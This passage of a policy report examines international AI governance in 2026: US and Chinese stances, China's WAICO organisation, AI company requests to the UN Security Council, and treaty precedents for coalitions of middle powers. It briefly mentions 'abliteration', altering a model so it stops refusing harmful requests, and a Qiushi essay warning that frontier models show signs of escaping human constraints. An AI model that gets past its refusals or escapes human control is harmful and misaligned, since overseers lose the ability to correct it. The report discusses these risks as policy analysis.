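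That logic applies to states that might build dangerous AI, which most African countries could not do soon. Denying a university in Nairobi a few hundred chips would make nobody safer. An agreement could give every country modest computing power without conditions and require inspections only for clusters large enough for frontier training. The ozone treaty set a precedent for treating members differently by giving developing countries extra time and money.

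Poorer countries often depend on models whose weights anyone can download. The Paris signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Strict controls on publishing weights would reduce that danger but leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Because nobody can recall weights once they are public, testing each model before release would be a better compromise than banning open models.

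The UN can include every country, as it did when it convened all 193 members for the Global Dialogue in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Macron's group was much smaller and included several frontier developers, so it could agree on technical commitments in a single meeting. But most other countries will see a rule written by nine countries as another decision made without them. A small group could develop the tests first and then seek wider agreement at the UN, provided that countries such as Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa helped write them.

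*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle powers should pool their computing power and talent to build competitive models, because relying on foreign AI leaves them open to pressure. These governments may also want a limit on dangerous development. They could pursue both goals if their joint project accepted the limit from the start. If they waited until they had caught up, India and others could reasonably claim the same right to catch up first, and each new laboratory would make the limit harder to agree on.

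## Would the US, China and the AI companies accept a global body?

The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and neither has offered to let an international body control how its developers use that power. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI outright. China supports it in principle and founded its own organisation in July 2026, but that organisation mainly spreads technology. The heads of leading American AI companies have asked for common standards, which they cannot impose on one another or on China. Other states could start a body for testing and incident reports without the United States and China, but it could not limit the most advanced AI.

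### What Washington objects to

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that Trump would deal with any harm through the existing justice system instead of new international rules.

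The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also opposed any new global governance structure and offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. He had given the Council much the same message a year earlier. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explains some of the hostility. It criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have influenced their standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

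Hacking is already a crime, so the Department of Justice can partly address incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and they answer to one government. If an American company's AI agent attacked a hospital in Johannesburg, the hospital would have no say in whether prosecutors took the case.

The American position leaves some room for cooperation. The United States is still a founding member of the international testing network, which has no power over anyone. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that every country could trust. So he does not object to verification, at least when the United States leads it and it concerns weapons. A narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons would probably have a better chance in Washington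 than a general AI agency.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and could pass stricter rules for American developers after they take control in January 2027. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends. Trump could veto a new bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

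Congress cannot make the president negotiate a treaty or vote for one at the UN. If a president signs a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, which means 67 votes when all 100 attend. The Senate can reach that number when the administration wants the agreement. In 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by 83 votes to 0, after the Reagan administration had helped to negotiate it. Congress can also pass an ordinary law authorising the president to join an international organisation, as it did for the International Labour Organization in 1934, but in that case too the president, Franklin Roosevelt, wanted to join.

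Before Trump's term ends in January 2029, Congress could help a global body most by creating an American regulator with a legal right to see AI companies' test results and incident reports. Regulators elsewhere could then ask it to share them, though the administration would still choose the regulator's head.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China published a plan for global AI governance on 26 July 2025 (Digital Watch Observatory, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Most of the plan's 13 points concern infrastructure, data, industry, innovation and help for poorer countries. One covers safety and calls for risk assessments, a testing system, shared information on threats and a way to respond to emergencies.

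The same day, China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to the global South's call to close the digital divide. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed that day. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

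SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists South Africa among WAICO's first 29 members. The list includes all the BRICS countries except Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates, or seven of the ten. Only Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are both on this list and on the first list of signatories to September's call for human control of frontier AI, so they are well placed to carry proposals between the two groups.

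Signing does not yet bind South Africa, because its constitution normally requires both houses of Parliament to approve a treaty. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Xinhua. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article (2026). Any state may apply to join. Members sit on a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. A member can leave with a year's notice.

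If nobody abstained, a decision among the 29 original members would need at least 14 votes, which is two-thirds of the minimum attendance of 20, rounded up. Magliveras calculates 13. With 38 members and one vote each, as few as 18 could adopt a decision if attendance were low. If all 38 voted, 13 could block a decision, and WAICO had 13 African members in August. China has no veto under this rule, but African governments could stop a proposal they disliked if they ratified the agreement and voted together.

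Magliveras worries more that China could dominate WAICO at the start, when few others have finished joining. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and a single vote would carry a decision if the other member present abstained.

Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may also consider each member's wealth. WAICO can earn revenue from projects, and it can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund WAICO, which would make it a poor judge of their models.

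### Does it regulate risk or spread technology?

WAICO mostly spreads technology. Three of the four purposes that Magliveras lists are to develop AI for people's benefit, widen cooperation and narrow the gap in access. The fourth is to address the risks of AI together. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source AI. None of its functions is to inspect a developer, test a model or stop a release, and the agreement covers only civilian AI.

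China describes the priorities in the same way. President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In November, the foreign ministry again emphasised practical cooperation and training. Members could give WAICO a larger role. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules without a new treaty. South Africa could ask the Council for a working group on independent evaluation. This would not require agreement from India or any other BRICS country outside WAICO.

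WAICO may exert most of its influence through standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's functions. A government that builds its health service on a Chinese model will find it easiest to buy compatible software and test that software by Chinese methods. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real choice or will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Open models reduce that danger because a country can keep running a copy without China's permission, though it would still depend on someone else for the next version.

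Ramaphosa has supported the same approach in BRICS. On 13 September he backed China's AI plan for the group but warned against the risks, according to the headline of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. He made his own proposal for independent evaluation the same day. The two ideas fit together well if evaluators can examine the models spread under China's plan, but not if the technology arrives first and is never tested.

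Ten days later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". China and the US both object to outsiders restricting their technology. But China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which would constrain it little as long as no UN body can inspect Chinese developers.

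Chinese official writing on the dangers of AI has become more urgent. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

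China has not offered to admit foreign inspectors for AI, but it already accepts them for chemical weapons, under a treaty that puts the same duties on the United States. The *Qiushi* essay makes it a little more plausible that China would consider equal inspections for AI, though the essay is not a negotiating position. A government with that fear is also more likely to see the race as Version 2 of the payoffs described earlier, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival restrains too.

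### What the companies asked the Security Council for

France convened the Council's meeting on 23 September and invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman told the members that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. Both wanted governments to set safeguards and prevent any one company or country from holding all the power.

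Amodei's requests were more specific. According to AsiaOne, he wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. He did not ask for an inspectorate or a global licence. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the speeches as an admission that companies cannot prevent a disaster alone.

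*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that France also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot. AsiaOne's account of the meeting quotes neither company. If only American companies had requested the standards, the Chinese government would see them as American.

The industry is also divided. Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk supported, also asked companies to give independent evaluators complete access. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Nvidia earns more when its customers race each other, so Huang has a stake in the question, as Amodei, Altman and Musk do.

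### Do they expect the rules to come?

Some critics suspect that AI companies ask for global rules because they know governments will not agree on any. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company risks little by asking. Suppose a binding rule would hurt a company ten times as much as the goodwill from a well-received speech would help it. A purely selfish company would gain by asking as long as its speech raised the chance of the rule by less than 10 percentage points. Trump had rejected international control the day before Amodei and Altman spoke, so a binding rule was unlikely whatever they said.

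Companies' responses to rules that might pass are better evidence of whether they would accept a global body. OpenAI called for an international authority in May 2023, but in the same period it lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from the largest developers. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign group that fights state AI laws.

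Anthropic's record matches its speeches more closely, with exceptions. It asked California to remove a provision from the 2024 bill that would have let the state penalise a company before any harm occurred, and then gave the amended bill only cautious support. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

Speaking out has also had negative consequences for Amodei. After his essay, Trump called the threat to humanity a "hoax", said that AI needed no safeguard except a president with a high IQ, and appeared to threaten AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory powers. Roytburg notes that Trump singled out Amodei by name. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is some evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted goodwill could have chosen a safer subject.

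A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. If each competitor would slow down only if the others did, a company does best to ask for a rule that binds everyone and keep racing until there is one. Continued racing therefore does not show that the request is insincere. Governments could test its sincerity by asking for something that needs no treaty, since a refusal would be better evidence than another speech. For example, a middle power could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to let its evaluators examine a model before release, on the terms they already give to testers in the United States and Britain.

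### Can a body start without the two leading states?

A treaty can take effect without some states because its negotiators decide how many members it needs to enter into force. Whether it achieves anything depends on what the absent states control.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Leading states | Main pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | The US and the main European producers joined early | Limits on trade |
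| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | All 44 states on a list | The US and China signed but never ratified | Detection of tests |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 40 states | The US, Russia and China stayed out | Stigma |
| WAICO, 2026 | 3 states | China ratified first; the US is outside | Access to technology |

The landmine treaty is the best precedent for starting without the major powers. It took effect in March 1999, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also made mines disreputable, so legal exports almost stopped and even the United States restricted their use for some years. Members benefited whether or not the United States joined, because clearing mines from their own fields protected their farmers.

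A limit on frontier AI would not work like this. Most of the countries likely to join a ban on training the largest models are not training them, so their promise would remove almost none of the danger. The stigma might still matter to companies that care about recruitment and reputation, but it can fade under military pressure. In 2025 Finland, which later led September's call on AI, decided to leave the landmine treaty because it feared Russia, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

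The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put more pressure on outsiders, because its early members made and used most of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to pay for poorer countries to switch. An AI coalition without the United States would instead be threatening to cut itself off from the main supplier.

The nuclear test ban treaty shows the danger of waiting for every state to agree. It cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it, and nine, including the United States and China, have not completed ratification. But its preparatory organisation still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI body could build test methods, train evaluators and collect incident reports while the leading states argued about limits.

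### Market access and chips

Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's economic output, and AI companies want to sell to them. In its response to the UN meetings, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute urged every country to license AI systems before developers build and release them, and to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

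Italy has already tested this power on a small scale. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and controls. But those changes cost little, and companies would resist more if told to delay a valuable model.

A coalition has more power than its members have separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule would cost a company 5% of its worldwide revenue. If a single country that provides 2% of that revenue imposed the rule, the company would leave rather than comply. If ten such countries imposed it together, the company would risk losing 20% and would do better to comply. This reasoning fails if customers cannot manage without the product, because their governments would then give in first.

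Market rules also apply only to what a company sells. The coalition could require tests before a model is released in Nairobi or Berlin, but the company could still train a more dangerous model and use it only internally. To cover such models, the coalition would have to make market access conditional on inspections of the company's American or Chinese laboratories, which the US or Chinese government could forbid.

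The chip supply chain lets a few middle powers apply harder pressure. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines with optics from the German company Zeiss, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory in AI chips. Together, the three countries' governments could stop sales of this equipment and memory to chipmakers whose customers rejected inspection.

This would work slowly, because the chips already in data centres and the machines already in factories would keep running for years. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source developed in California. The equipment makers would lose their largest customers. The threat is most credible as part of an agreement with Washington, which has used Dutch and Japanese export controls against China.

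### Coalitions of middle powers and their critics

President Macron proposed at the General Assembly that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model. 정 describes this as a third way that would keep those countries from depending on either the United States or China. Macron said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar case, and if a coalition had its own model, its citizens would lose less when it shut out an unsafe foreign one.

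Scale is the obvious difficulty. Even if all countries outside the United States and China pooled half of the computing power they have in the largest known clusters, which would be very hard, they would have a fifteenth of the American total. Publishing the weights would also give the model to every state that had refused to join.

Economic retaliation is the more immediate danger. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks. Canada signed September's call on frontier AI, and could expect similar pressure if it tried to enforce such a call. A coalition could agree in advance to share the losses from retaliation, but none of the AI declarations of 2026 includes such a promise.

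China's complaint about cliques is partly self-serving, because WAICO is also a group that one leading state assembled. But such groups do have a real weakness, because a Western coalition and WAICO could adopt rival tests, as could a BRICS laboratory and the existing testing network. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa could ask each group to recognise results from the other's laboratories.

### Joining later

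Powerful states sometimes join a treaty long after others have started it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992. At the current speed of AI development, a delay that long would make an AI treaty useless, so its founders would need to make joining easy from the start.

Nuclear-weapon-free zones offer one model. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states signed in 1967, has a separate protocol in which the five nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to threaten its members with nuclear weapons. All five had ratified it by 1979. Africa's Treaty of Pelindaba, named after the site where South Africa did much of its nuclear research, has a similar protocol. An AI treaty could likewise bind its members to the full set of duties and offer the United States and China a short protocol on incident reports and common tests.

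The founders could write limits on frontier AI into the treaty that would apply only once both the United States and China had accepted them and inspectors had shown that they could verify compliance. Neither country would then have to stop while the other carried on. In both versions of the race described earlier, a country that made this conditional promise would lose nothing if its rival refused and gain 3 points if its rival agreed. The promise depends entirely on verification, because in Version 1 a state that signed and then cheated undetected would still get 6 points. It also would not slow the race while either government refused to accept the limits.
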